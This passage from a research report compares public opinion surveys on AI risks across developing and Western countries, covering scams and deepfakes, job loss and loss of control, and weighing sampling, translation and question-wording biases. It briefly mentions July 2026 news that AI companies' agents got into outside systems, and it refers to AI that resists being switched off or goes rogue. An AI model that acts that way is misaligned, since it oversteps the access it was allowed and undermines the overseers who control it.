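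With the new sample, excitement about AI rose by 14 points, belief in its benefits by 13 and claimed understanding of it by 15, while nervousness fell by two. Real opinion may have changed that year, but excitement was falling in most of the other countries this report follows, and three positive measures jumped at once, so the richer sample seems a much more likely explanation. An older online survey is consistent with this. Adgully's *AI has more benefits than drawbacks believe 71% urban Indians* reports the result of Ipsos's online interviews with about 500 Indians in late 2021. That 71% is higher than any figure from the three years of mostly face-to-face interviews.

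So affluent online samples in India seem to inflate hope considerably but barely change nervousness. If the same is true elsewhere, part of the 30-point gap in excitement between middle-income and Western countries comes from who Ipsos reached, while the seven-point gap in nervousness is less affected. One country's change of method is weak evidence for this, but the direction of the effect is plausible because Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI.

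Interview methods can also vary within one survey. The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* relied mainly on phone interviews but used web questionnaires in Germany and the United States. People may answer differently by phone than online, so any gap between these two countries and the others could reflect the interview method or a real difference in opinion.

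### Opinions about something unfamiliar

In Pew's survey, 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians said they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 53% of Japanese. In India, 35% said they had heard nothing at all, and another 19% couldn't or wouldn't say. Yet 74% of Indians described how they felt about AI in daily life, so at least 28% of Indian adults gave an opinion on AI without having reported hearing of it.

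Pollsters differ in how they treat people who haven't heard of AI, and this changes whose views they count. Pew put its question to everyone. Gallup asks whether people have heard of AI and skips the questions on use and attitudes for those who haven't. If Pew had done the same, its Indian result would have described fewer than half of adults. Neither approach is wrong, but Gallup and Pew figures for India will describe different populations even if both samples are perfect.

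Participants in Gallup's interviews found a short, abstract definition of AI, as technology that does things usually requiring human thinking, more confusing than helpful. Pew's introduction is similarly abstract, apart from its two examples. Without prompting, people generally took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean AI in general. Someone who thinks of AI as chatbots is unlikely to think of a bank's credit-scoring model when asked about the risks of AI.

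"Don't know" answers are hard to interpret because unfamiliarity with AI doesn't fully explain them. In Pew's survey, between 1% and 6% of people gave no answer to the mood question in the thirteen countries surveyed by phone, compared with 5% to 26% in the ten countries with face-to-face interviews. Nine of those ten are middle-income countries, which suggests that unfamiliarity plays a role. But the tenth is Israel, a rich country where only 18% had heard nothing about AI, and 16% of Israelis gave no answer. In Brazil and Indonesia only 5% gave no answer, although far more people there had heard nothing about AI. Low awareness clearly contributes in India, but interviewing methods and local habits must matter as well, and Pew's design can't separate these causes.

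### Translation and borrowed lists

English speakers distinguish between "concerned", "worried", "nervous" and "afraid", and a translator into Hindi, Swahili or Indonesian has to decide how strong a word to use. More people will say they feel this way if the word is milder. Pollsters often have a second translator put the text back into English, which catches outright mistakes but may miss a difference in strength.

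This affects rankings in a way that agreement bias mostly doesn't. As a rough model, a country's score for a risk is the sum of three parts:

*reported concern = actual concern + habit of agreeing + effect of the translated wording*

The habit of agreeing raises all of a country's scores by a similar amount, so it cancels out in a comparison of Kenya's scores for fraud and job loss, but not in a comparison of Kenya's and Canada's scores for fraud. The wording effect is specific to one item in one language, so it affects both comparisons. If the Swahili phrase for "fraud" is more alarming than the one for "job loss", fraud will rank too high among Kenyans who answered in Swahili, even if the survey has no other flaws.

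Adapting questions to each country has a similar drawback. Gallup now defines AI by naming familiar tools, with different examples in different countries. This should help people understand the question, but Indians and Britons are then answering slightly different questions. Lau and Nugroho say that Gallup will check whether its definition produces comparable answers. Their 48 interviews could uncover misunderstandings but could not show how common each one is in a given country.

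Surveys can also miss local concerns when they use a list of risks written elsewhere. If researchers in rich countries base the list on risks they already discuss, Kenyans may rank the items sincerely but have no way to mention a digital identity scheme they can't refuse. Asking people in developing countries to help write the list would help more than interviewing more of them.

### Which comparisons hold up

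The most reliable finding from these surveys is the order of risks within one country, provided that everyone rated the same list in the same survey, because a general tendency to agree or to sound alarmed mostly cancels out. The scores must also be far enough apart to rank, which India's in 2025 were not. Ipsos allows for an error of five points either way for samples of 500, the size it uses in Indonesia. The order also applies only to the people sampled. Kenyans who are online may well rank deepfakes above crop failure blamed on bad AI advice, while farmers may do the reverse.

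Comparing levels of concern in two countries requires the same question in the same survey, but even then the samples can differ. Forrester found that Indians are more worried than Australians, but its Indian sample covered city residents, while its Australian sample covered adults in general. Pew's samples are the best for this purpose because they are meant to represent whole adult populations, although the non-answers need checking each time. In Ipsos' data, comparing Brazil with Indonesia is fairer than comparing either with Germany, because the Brazilian and Indonesian samples both lean towards connected people.

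Percentages from different surveys aren't comparable, so the gap between Pew's 19% and GlobeScan's 40% isn't evidence of anything about India. How people rank the risks can still be compared across surveys. If a face-to-face poll and an online panel both find Nigerians more worried about fraud than about losing control of AI, the agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone, because the two methods tend to have different errors.

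## How high do scams, deepfakes and misinformation rank?

Scams, deepfakes and misinformation rank near the top of most lists of AI risks, but no higher in developing countries than in the West. Mexicans and Argentines rank them about where Americans and Germans do, Brazilians perhaps rank them a little lower, and Indians, Nigerians and South Africans rank them lower still. The rankings of these harms don't support many writers' expectation that people in poorer countries put everyday harms first.

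The best evidence comes from two large studies in which people in every surveyed country rated the same list of harms. Both rely mostly on online samples, and neither covers Kenya or Indonesia.

### What people fear and what they have seen

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (Gillespie et al., University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) asked people in 47 countries how concerned they were about each of 13 possible harms and whether they had personally experienced or observed it.

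| Possible harm from AI | % at least moderately concerned | % who have experienced or observed it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risks | 85 | 44 |
| Loss of human interaction | 83 | 55 |
| Misinformation or disinformation | 82 | 52 |
| Deskilling and dependency | 82 | 48 |
| Loss of privacy or intellectual property | 82 | 41 |
| Manipulation or harmful use | 81 | 40 |
| Job loss | 80 | 42 |
| System failure | 79 | 46 |
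| Human rights being undermined | 79 | 34 |
| Inaccurate outcomes | 77 | 54 |
| Disadvantage from unequal access to AI | 76 | 40 |
| Environmental impact | 69 | 34 |
| Bias or unfair treatment | 68 | 31 |

Misinformation, which here includes deepfakes, ties for third place. Fraud is not a separate category, so someone who lost money to a voice-cloning scam might report it under cybersecurity, misinformation or "manipulation or harmful use", all of which are in the top six. But the top seven are within five points of each other, so their exact order means little. People also answered about a particular application of AI rather than AI in general, and some may not have been thinking of scam calls.

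Averaged over all the harms, about the same share of people are concerned in emerging economies (78%) as in advanced ones (79%). The harms ranked highest and lowest are also similar. In almost every country, people worry most about either cybersecurity or the loss of human contact, although job loss comes first or joint first in five emerging economies, including Nigeria. Bias or environmental impact comes last in every country. The study plots the national figures for each harm as dots without printing the numbers, so readers can't compare misinformation's exact rank between countries.

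Across all 47 countries, 70% of people find it hard to trust online information because they can't tell whether it is real or AI-generated, and 64% are concerned that AI-generated content or bots are manipulating elections. Both figures may be too high, because respondents were asked to agree or disagree with statements and some people tend to agree regardless of the content. The figures show that worry about false information is common, but not how it ranks against other harms.

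### The same list in 21 countries

An Ipsos survey for Google gives national figures. In September and October 2025, Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries, including India, Nigeria and Brazil. Respondents rated eight concerns about AI from 1 (not at all concerning) to 10 (extremely concerning). One concern was that AI could spread more "harmful content online, including fraud and scams, deepfakes, and misinformation and disinformation", and another was that "bad actors" could use AI for harmful and illegal activities.

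The table shows how people in each country scored harmful content, where it ranks among the eight concerns, and how far its score is above or below that country's average for all eight. The last measure is the most useful for comparing countries, because it largely removes the effect of some countries giving higher or lower scores overall.

| | Harmful content: score | Rank among eight concerns | Difference from the country's average | Illegal use by bad actors: score |
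|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.62 | 2nd | +0.50 | 7.88 |
| United States | 8.09 | 2nd | +0.36 | 8.15 |
| United Kingdom | 7.92 | 2nd | +0.24 | 7.57 |
| Argentina | 7.09 | 2nd | +0.22 | 7.59 |
| Mexico | 7.25 | 2nd | +0.20 | 7.55 |
| France | 7.44 | 4th | +0.09 | 7.95 |
| Brazil | 6.95 | 4th | +0.02 | 7.60 |
| India | 6.61 | 6th | −0.05 | 6.69 |
| South Africa | 7.16 | 6th | −0.08 | 7.39 |
| Nigeria | 6.52 | 6th | −0.18 | 7.04 |

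Harmful content is among the top three concerns in eight of the ten Western countries surveyed. It ranks fourth in France and sixth in Ireland. It is in the top three in only two of the six developing countries. On average, it scores 0.23 points higher than the other concerns in the Western countries and 0.02 points higher in the developing ones.

That gap is small for a ten-point scale. With about 1,000 people per country, a difference of less than about 0.2 between two concerns could easily be due to chance. This makes several of the ranks less informative than they look:

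- In Brazil, illegal use by bad actors is clearly first, but the next five concerns all score between 6.91 and 7.00. Fourth place there is really a five-way tie for second.
- In India, all eight concerns score between 6.47 and 6.80. As in the Ipsos survey where Indians agreed about equally with ten very different statements, there is almost no order to interpret.
- Nigeria has a real order. People there worry most that relying on AI will weaken critical thinking, at 7.26, which is well above the 6.52 for harmful content.

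Nigerians are also more divided about harmful content than the average suggests. While 26% gave it the maximum score of 10, 13% gave it a 1, "not at all concerning", the largest share in any of the 21 countries and far more than the 2% in the United States. Between 8% and 13% of Nigerians gave a 1 to each of the eight concerns, so many of them may be the same people giving every concern the lowest score. Harmful content's low rank in Nigeria depends heavily on this minority. If we leave out everyone who gave a 1, its average rises to about 7.3, level with privacy, job loss and the threat to creative work.

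Counting only the people who gave a 10 also raises the rank of harmful content in Nigeria, to joint third, and in Brazil, to second. By the same measure, it ranks joint first in the United States and Britain and second in Germany. So the choice of measure can close most of the gap, but it doesn't make harmful content rank higher in Nigeria or Brazil than in these Western countries.

### Is fraud hidden in another answer?

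The harmful-content question combines four problems that people may not think of together, and respondents must give one number for all four. Fraud takes someone's money, while misinformation may only annoy them or mislead their neighbours. If Nigerians worry a great deal about scams but little about false news, their answers would not show it.

Fraud also fits the question about illegal use by bad actors, which scores much higher than harmful content in Nigeria (by 0.52 points) and Brazil (by 0.65). The difference is only 0.06 in the United States, and in Britain harmful content scores higher. Nigerians and Brazilians may think of scams mainly as crimes, and Britons as something they come across online. But respondents may equally have had hacking or terrorism in mind, so we can't treat the higher score as a measure of concern about fraud.

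Crime or deception, whichever ranks higher in each country, comes first or second in 14 of the 16 Western and developing countries. The exceptions are South Africa, where the higher of the two comes fourth, and India, where the order means little. By this generous measure, Brazil and Nigeria look much like the West, but not more worried.

An earlier survey in the same series provides a rough check because it covered a remedy instead of a threat. In autumn 2024, Ipsos asked half of its respondents in each country how excited they were about seven uses of AI, including flagging inaccurate or misleading content. This use ranked third in the United States, Britain, Germany and Brazil, behind two medical uses. It ranked fifth in South Africa, sixth in Nigeria and last in India.

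| % "extremely" or "very" excited, 2024 | Flagging misleading content | Discovering medicines | Creating images, audio and visuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 36 | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 29 | 41 | 27 |
| Germany | 39 | 50 | 35 |
| Brazil | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| South Africa | 48 | 59 | 56 |
| India | 47 | 65 | 60 |
| Nigeria | 61 | 79 | 77 |

More Nigerians than Americans are excited about every use on the list, including flagging misleading content, but relative to the other uses, flagging matters less to Nigerians. Some people who worry about misleading content may be unexcited about the tool because they doubt it would work or fear censorship. Still, a different question put to different people a year earlier showed a similar split between the countries, so the 2025 pattern is less likely to be a fluke of wording.

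Who took part could have skewed both surveys in the same way. Outside the United States, Ipsos recruited people through online panels and "river" sampling, which invites people while they browse other sites. In the United States, it used a randomly recruited panel. In 2025, 88% of the Nigerian sample and 86% of the Indian sample had used an AI tool in the past year, compared with 54% of Americans and 62% of Britons. Pew's face-to-face samples in Nigeria and India, by contrast, included many people who had never heard of AI.

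Heavy use might partly explain why harmful content ranks low in these samples, since people who use AI daily have more reason to think about what it does to their own skills and privacy. The three samples with the highest use, in Nigeria, India and the United Arab Emirates, all put harmful content sixth. But use alone doesn't determine the ranking, because people in Singapore and South Korea, where 72% had used AI, put it first and second. The surveys also don't show how people who rarely go online would rank these harms, even though someone with a basic phone can still get a scam call.

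### Does worry follow exposure?

Across the 13 harms in the Melbourne study, the correlation between the share of people who are concerned about a harm and the share who have experienced or observed it is about 0.6. Most of that correlation comes from bias and environmental impact, which few people fear or report seeing. Without those two, it falls to about 0.2. Inaccurate outcomes are the second most commonly experienced harm but only the tenth most feared, perhaps because a wrong answer from a chatbot is usually easy to live with. Cybersecurity is the most feared harm, but five others are more commonly experienced.

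Comparing countries gives even less support. The study's charts rank 47 countries by how many people are concerned about AI-related cybersecurity risks and by how many have experienced or observed them. India is second for experience but 33rd for concern, and Nigeria is 14th for experience but 45th for concern. Germany is 46th for experience and 17th for concern, while Brazil is near the middle on both. Excluding Finland and Poland, whose places on one chart are unclear, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.3, so people in countries with more reported experience tend to be slightly less concerned.

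Comparisons between countries can't show how being hacked affects a person's level of worry. A third factor probably affects both country rankings, most likely how much people use AI. According to Gillespie and colleagues, 80% of people in emerging economies use it regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. Frequent users have more chances to see something go wrong, and they also trust AI more. Given that difference in use, the gap in reported harm is modest. On average across the 13 harms, 46% of people in emerging economies have experienced or observed a given harm, compared with 40% in advanced economies.

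Reported experience is also a poor measure of exposure to deception. It counts people who saw a deepfake on the news along with people who lost their savings to one. It also misses deepfakes that fool people, because the victims don't know AI was involved. In the Melbourne study, only 47% of people were confident they could identify AI-generated misinformation. Reported exposure could therefore be higher in a country where people are good at spotting fakes than in one where people are fooled by them.

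Recorded losses would be a better test than memory, but banks and police also often can't tell whether the voice on the phone was synthetic, even though they usually know how much money the victim sent. A rise in losses after 2023 could reflect voice cloning, the spread of mobile payments or better reporting. To see whether worry rises with exposure, researchers would need to ask the same people about specific incidents, the money they lost and their views of AI, preferably surveying them both before and after an incident.

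### A threat and a defence

Worry about harmful content is much more closely linked to whether people think AI is helping or harming security in general. In the 2025 survey for Google, people also said whether AI was currently having a positive or negative effect on "the way we keep information and systems secure".

| % of adults, 2025 | AI helps security | AI harms security |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 81 | 8 |
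| South Africa | 71 | 13 |
| India | 63 | 17 |
| Brazil | 62 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 43 | 27 |
| Germany | 37 | 30 |
| United States | 28 | 32 |

Across the 21 countries, the share of people who say AI is harming security correlates with the score for harmful content at about 0.8. This could simply reflect people's general mood about AI, which would affect both answers. But given the rest of the evidence, how worried people in a country say they are about AI-enabled deception seems to depend more on what they think of AI than on how much harm they report.

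Belief that AI helps security weakened slightly in several of these countries over the previous year. In Nigeria, the share who saw a major positive effect fell from 70% to 61%. In Germany, the share who saw any positive effect fell from 44% to 37%, while in Brazil it stayed at 62%. The gap between Nigeria and the West remained large despite these changes.

People in developing countries also rate AI's potential to combat scams, fraud and cyberattacks more highly. On a scale from 1 to 10, Nigerians give it 7.69, Brazilians 7.37 and Indians 7.09, compared with 6.54 in Britain, 6.29 in Germany and 5.73 in the United States. But Nigerians and Brazilians score nearly all of AI's possible benefits highly, and they rank this one fifth of eight, while Americans, Britons and Germans rank it fourth. Indians rank it third, though their scores are again close together. The higher scores are therefore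 weak evidence that people who face more fraud are especially keen on protection.

### Closer to home without ranking higher

Everyday AI harms could feel more pressing in developing countries even if they rank no higher. Losing a week's wages to a scammer does more damage to someone without savings, and a victim may have no bank that will refund the money or police unit that will take the case. Neither study collected data on losses or redress, so neither can test this directly. But if weak redress made people single out AI-enabled fraud, we would expect harmful content to rank higher in Nigeria and India than in Germany. It ranks lower in Nigeria, and in India it barely stands out from the other concerns.

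One possible reason is that these questions measure worry about AI rather than worry about fraud. Nigerians and Indians were dealing with scam calls and false rumours long before voice cloning existed. Someone who gets fraudulent messages every week may fear them more than most Germans do and still think AI adds little to the problem. Someone who rarely encountered fraud before AI may see AI as the main cause. No survey here tested this explanation, but one could easily do so by asking people how worried they are about scams, then how much worse they think AI makes them.

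In Nigeria and South Africa, respondents gave higher average scores to the loss of thinking skills, threats to privacy and creative work, and the loss of jobs than to AI scams and deepfakes. This is evidence against the claim that people in developing countries are unusual in ranking scams and deepfakes first. But a low ranking in some countries isn't enough reason for a government to treat fraud as a minor problem.

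## How high does job loss rank?

People in developing countries are more likely than Westerners to fear losing their own jobs to AI. That makes job loss the best candidate so far for an everyday harm that worries them more than it worries Westerners. But most surveys measure worry about job loss on its own, so they don't show whether people rank it above other risks.

The few available rankings are mixed. In the Melbourne study, job loss ranked in the middle worldwide but first or joint first in five emerging economies, including Nigeria. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll in which job displacement was among the most common fears, alongside loss of control and misuse. In that poll, worry about white-collar and entry-level jobs was especially strong in advanced economies. Job loss therefore ranks near the top in some developing countries, but there is no good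 evidence that it does in most.

### Fear for one's own job

The University of Toronto's Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence survey (GPO-AI) covered all five countries this report follows except Nigeria. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*, researchers surveyed more than 1,000 people in each of 21 countries in October and November 2023. They asked people how likely it was that a computer or machine would replace them in their job within ten years.

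Articles about the survey often give only the share who answered "definitely yes". Voronoi's *Will AI Replace Jobs?*, which charts all four answers, puts this share at 36% in India, 31% in Pakistan, 23% in South Africa and 20% in Kenya, compared with 18% in the United States and 5% in Japan. The share was lower in Indonesia (16%) and Brazil (14%) than in the United States, but another 60% of Indonesians answered "probably yes", so 76% expected a machine to replace them, the highest share of any country. Japan's combined total, 43%, is higher than Germany's (34%) or Britain's (38%).

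When both "yes" answers are counted, the share is higher in each of the nine middle-income countries than in any of the nine Western countries. The middle-income countries range from 55% in Argentina to 76% in Indonesia, with an average of 66%. The Western countries range from 34% in Germany to 49% in Spain, with an average of 43%. No other comparison in the surveys covered so far separates developing and Western countries so clearly.

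These answers are predictions, though, and someone can expect to be replaced in ten years without worrying about it. The answers are also three years old. The samples probably over-represented people who are online, since 40% of respondents had used ChatGPT when it was less than a year old.

A newer survey asked 60,458 adults in 61 countries how worried they were that AI could replace their jobs. Gallup International, a network of pollsters separate from the American company Gallup, conducted it between October 2025 and January 2026. Worldwide, 36% were worried and 46% were not, according to The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*. The net score, the percentage worried minus the percentage not worried, was +40 in India and +36 in Indonesia. The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (2026) gives +9 for Malaysia, +2 for Thailand and −21 for Australia. Western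 Europe scored −22.

Net scores were +7 in low-income economies, 0 in middle-income ones and −20 in high-income ones. If a similar share of people take a side in each group, a 20-point difference in net score means a difference of about ten points in the share who are worried, which is smaller than the 23-point gap in GPO-AI. Scores also vary widely among middle-income countries, from +61 in the Philippines to −40 in Kazakhstan.

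The net scores count everyone, so they understate workers' fears wherever many adults have no paid job. In Pakistan, for example, The Express Tribune reports that "only 13%" of people were worried, but 52% had no paid work and about 26% gave no answer. More than half of the remaining 23% or so were worried.

S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) found that about two-thirds of internet users in India thought AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half in the United States. But South Koreans were as likely as Indians to think so, and the Chinese were about as likely as Americans. So this worry is not always more common in middle-income countries than in rich ones.

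### Other people's jobs

The difference between developing and Western countries reverses when the question is about workers in general. In the 2025 survey for Google, Ipsos asked whether AI in the workplace would create new jobs and ultimately help workers, or eliminate jobs and ultimately hurt them. The table compares the answers with those to GPO-AI's question about people's own jobs.

| % of respondents | Expect a machine to replace them in their own job within ten years (2023) | AI will eliminate jobs and hurt workers (2025) | Will have to find a new role or industry within five years (2025) | AI will change the economy for the better (2025) |
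|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 76 | – | – | – |
| India | 75 | 37 | 31 | 54 |
| Kenya | 66 | – | – | – |
| South Africa | 61 | 55 | 18 | 53 |
| Brazil | 57 | 41 | 19 | 50 |
| Nigeria | – | 27 | 10 | 78 |
| United States | 48 | 67 | 14 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 38 | 62 | 15 | 36 |
| Germany | 34 | 61 | 11 | 44 |

On average, 60% of people in the ten Western countries expected AI to hurt workers, compared with 41% in the six developing ones. In all eight Western countries covered by both surveys, people were more pessimistic about workers in general than about their own jobs, while in all five developing countries covered by both, they were more pessimistic about their own jobs. The Western pattern is well established. A review by Dreksler and colleagues found that most people in North America and Europe don't expect AI to replace them in the next few years, although people generally think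 it will raise unemployment.

The GPO-AI and Ipsos questions differ in form as well as subject, so the results don't establish that Indians fear for their own jobs and Americans for other people's. GPO-AI asked a yes-or-no question, which is open to agreement bias, while Ipsos made people choose between a hopeful and a gloomy statement.

Two other questions help to separate these effects. *Malaysians Worry They'll Lose Their Jobs to AI, Says Survey* (Al Muzayen, 2025) describes a 2025 Ipsos survey in which an average of 65% of people in 33 countries believed AI would cause significant job losses. Two developing countries, Indonesia (the most anxious country) and Malaysia (73%), were above average even though the question was about jobs in general. The second question, in the survey for Google, was about people's own futures, but they had to pick from a list of things they would do in the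 next five years because of AI. On average, 16% in the developing countries and 13% in the Western ones picked finding an entirely new role or industry. Without India, the developing countries would average about 14%.

The form of the question seems to matter at least as much as whose job it concerns. The time frame matters too, since many people who expect a machine to replace them within ten years may not expect it within five. Gallup International's question is less prone to agreement bias than GPO-AI's because it asked people how worried they were instead of whether they agreed with a statement. It still found more fear in poorer countries, which suggests that the gap is real but smaller than the GPO-AI figures imply.

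### Good for the economy, bad for my job

GPO-AI found that people in India, Indonesia, Kenya and China felt especially positive about AI, and between 66% and 76% of people in those countries expected a machine to replace them. People in France, the United States, Canada and Britain felt the most negative, yet fewer than half in each country expected to be replaced.

A person can expect AI to help the economy and hurt some workers without contradiction, because an economy can grow while particular workers lose out. In the Google survey, 53% of South Africans expected AI to change the economy for the better and 55% expected it to eliminate jobs and hurt workers, so at least 8% expected both. One South African in Gallup's test interviews said that AI "can very easily replace me in my industries" but could also make the world better for everybody. Another was proud of using ChatGPT as the "15th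 employee" of his company but uneasy about what AI would do to jobs in South Africa.

People may see AI as a way to earn a living as well as a threat to one. Among Nigerians who had used AI, 80% had used it to explore starting a business, making more money or changing careers. The figure was 66% in India and 48% in Brazil, but 31% in Britain and 17% in the United States. Someone who often changes jobs, or runs a small trade alongside a job, could reasonably expect AI to end one source of income and create another.

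Nigeria also shows that people can be optimistic about AI's effect on work and still rank job loss high among its risks. Only 27% of Nigerians in the Google survey thought AI would hurt workers, the lowest share of any country, and 69% expected their work to become easier. Yet in the Melbourne study, job loss ranks first or ties for first on Nigeria's list. Nigerians seem less pessimistic about jobs than most people, but they are even less worried about most other AI harms.

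### First jobs

Fear that young people won't find a first job could be separate from both of these, because AI can lead firms to stop hiring without laying anyone off. The evidence is thin and mostly indirect, since worrying about keeping a job isn't the same as worrying about getting a first one. Gallup International found younger people somewhat more worried about their jobs than older people. According to S&P Global, US adults under 35 are the most likely to think AI could replace them, and young Indians strongly agree that it will replace jobs.

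In a survey of young people in lower-income countries and Britain, reported by the technology magazine Stuff, half of respondents expected AI to improve their employment and economic opportunities within five years. The share concerned about AI's effect on their future income ranged from 32% to 50% across the lower-income countries.

The wider public doesn't seem to see students as AI's main losers. In all 21 countries in the Google survey, more people thought AI was "very likely" to benefit university students than thought it was very likely to benefit workers. The shares were 85% and 71% in Nigeria, 55% and 39% in India, and 36% and 11% in Germany. But respondents may have been thinking of help with coursework, which does little for graduates if employers have stopped recruiting. GhanaWeb's *49% of jobs face AI disruption* (2026) covers a survey by the consultancy PwC that identifies entry-level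 jobs as the most at risk in Africa, although African employees were more optimistic than employees elsewhere.

### Fear and measured exposure

If people worried in proportion to how much of their work AI could affect, Westerners would worry more than people in developing countries. The ILO's *Generative AI and Jobs*, a 2025 study by the UN's labour agency, estimates that one worker in four worldwide is in an occupation exposed to generative AI. The share is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones, because rich countries have more office work and poor ones more farming and manual work. India, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia are middle-income countries, so their exposure probably lies in between.

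Exposure does not predict unemployment, because AI might take over an exposed task or help the worker to do it better. The World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* describes its researchers' own version of the measure. They break each job into tasks, give each task an exposure level, combine these into a value for the job, and use labour force surveys to count how many people do that job. Partial automation could also leave people in work with fewer responsibilities, stagnant wages and less security, as allAfrica's *AI Threatens One in Four Jobs* explains.

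The mismatch between fear and exposure arises partly because the two measures cover different people. The 11% figure includes farmers and street traders, while online surveys mainly reach educated city-dwellers, whose jobs are more exposed than the average job in their country.

The ILO study also measures exposure to generative AI, whereas GPO-AI asked about any computer or machine, which includes factory robots. Voronoi cites a study that found Indian employment concentrated in low-skill work with a high risk of automation, almost the opposite of what a generative AI index would suggest. Some people do seem to be thinking of factories. In the Google survey, South Africans who doubted that workers would benefit from AI most often named manufacturing workers as the likely losers (55%), compared with 28% for workers in professional services.

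Losing a job can also do more harm in a poorer country. An informal worker usually has no contract, severance pay or unemployment insurance, and may support several relatives. A one-in-ten chance of losing that income could reasonably frighten someone more than a one-in-three chance would frighten a German with a year of benefits. Gallup International found less educated people more worried (+1) than highly educated ones (−14), even though office jobs are the most exposed. That fits this explanation, but the scores pool people from all countries, and poorer countries have more people with little schooling, so the difference may partly reflect the gap between countries. Informality also explains only why people worry, not why 75% of Indians in GPO-AI thought replacement was likely.

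**Outsourcing and call centres.** National exposure figures can hide a threat concentrated in one industry. If an American bank automates its customer service, call-centre workers in Manila or Nairobi may lose work even if no local firm adopts AI. *AI and the Global South Workforce* predicts that call centres and back offices will hire fewer entry-level workers and that some work will return to rich countries, but without mass layoffs. The Philippines, which has a huge outsourcing industry, was the most worried country in Gallup International's survey, followed by India and then Indonesia, Peru and Ecuador. But the last three depend far less on call centres, and even in India the industry employs only a small share of workers. The threat to these jobs may alarm many more people, including workers' relatives, people who see news coverage and students who hoped to join the industry, but none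 of the surveys tested this.

Employers' reports don't yet match workers' fears. In a separate survey of businesses, S&P Global found that AI had slightly increased net employment in Brazil, made no net difference in India and reduced it in Britain. The survey covered what firms had done so far, whereas workers were asked about the future, and it left out people who work for themselves. Among large companies worldwide, the share reporting job cuts because of AI had risen by eight percentage points in a year, so workers may be right to expect losses, even if they fear more than have happened so far.

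## Do people in developing countries fear loss of control and large-scale misuse less?

There is no good evidence that people in developing countries fear losing control of AI less than Westerners do, mainly because pollsters have seldom asked them. They are more hopeful about AI in general, but when Ipsos asked before the release of GPT-4, people in India and Indonesia were more likely than average to expect trouble from a rogue AI program. The evidence on deliberate misuse is better. People in developing countries give misuse lower scores than Westerners do, but they rank it about as high among their worries about AI.

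Nearly all of this polling predates July 2026, when news broke that agents run by AI companies had got into outside systems.

### The Public First poll

Public First, a London consultancy, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and released the results in mid-June 2026. Seven are developing countries (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam). The other eight are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and Poland. According to GZERO Media, just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. The most common fears about AI included loss of human control over advanced systems, job displacement and misuse by bad actors.

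So loss of control is a mainstream worry in a large international sample, nearly half of it probably from developing countries. But GZERO Media reports the fears only for the whole sample, so we can't tell which countries the worried respondents came from. If each country supplied the same number of people, and 31% of all respondents named loss of control, the share could be 31% in every country, or 45% in the eight richer countries and 15% in the seven developing ones. The poll therefore fits both the expectation that developing countries differ from richer ones and the expectation that they are similar.

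Press descriptions of this poll are also imprecise. Constantin (2026), in *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, writes that "a clear majority" in 11 countries, including Canada, Britain and France, believed China was ahead of the United States in AI. For those three, Chen (2026), in *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, gives "at least 40 per cent", which need not be a majority. The phrase "among the most common concerns" is even less precise.

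The countries do differ clearly on the more general question of whether AI will make society better or worse. The five Western countries were the most negative, led by the United States and Canada. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

Gallup found a similar split in a survey of 37 countries with Microsoft. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern overall, but that worry is high in Western countries. *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* (Cave) reports that, on average, 72% of people felt curious, happy or excited about AI and 41% felt worried, sad or angry, and that the seven Western countries in the survey dominated the list of the most concerned. Five of those seven are English-speaking (the other two are Malta and the Netherlands), so this may partly reflect the same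 pattern as Ipsos' data, where the gap in nervousness came entirely from English-speaking countries.

None of this measures fear of losing control, because people who are hopeful about AI overall can still dread one particular outcome.

The optimism doesn't seem to come from thinking AI is unimportant. Chen reports that more than 90% of Public First's respondents believed AI would transform the world. If the national samples were about equal in size, at least 78% of respondents in the seven developing countries must have agreed, even if everyone who disagreed lived there.

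Many respondents said that scenarios in which AI "takes control" were a major source of anxiety. In everyday speech, that phrase could describe a system that resists being switched off, a welfare office where software makes every decision and nobody hears appeals, or a society that has gradually let machines do its thinking. Only the first is clearly loss of control as AI safety researchers use the term. The other two are close to the harms that Orembo describes in Africa.

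The same ambiguity affects apparently direct evidence that Westerners worry more. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) found concern about loss of control "more pronounced" in Australia and New Zealand than in its other markets. But EY links this concern to people's willingness to delegate decisions to AI. Its respondents may have been thinking about keeping control of their own choices, such as what to buy, rather than about AI systems escaping human control.

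### An older question about rogue AI

Before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Ipsos asked 24,471 adults in 34 countries what they expected to happen that year. The World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023) reports that an average of 27% thought a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world. The share was significantly higher in India, Indonesia and China. The average had barely changed since the previous year's survey.

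This is the most direct evidence against the idea that only rich countries worry about runaway AI, and it is fairly weak. Indians may be more willing to call things likely, since they readily agreed with all kinds of statements in Ipsos' 2025 survey. One could check whether they also gave higher odds to the other events in the predictions survey. If they did, the result would mostly reflect how Indians answer Ipsos' questions.

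Indonesia's result is harder to dismiss this way, because Indonesians clearly distinguished between those statements and agreed least that AI products make them nervous. They seem to have been relatively relaxed about AI products they might use, but more ready than most people to believe that a rogue program could cause trouble somewhere in the world. These views are compatible, so low nervousness about AI products is a poor guide to what people think about losing control of AI.

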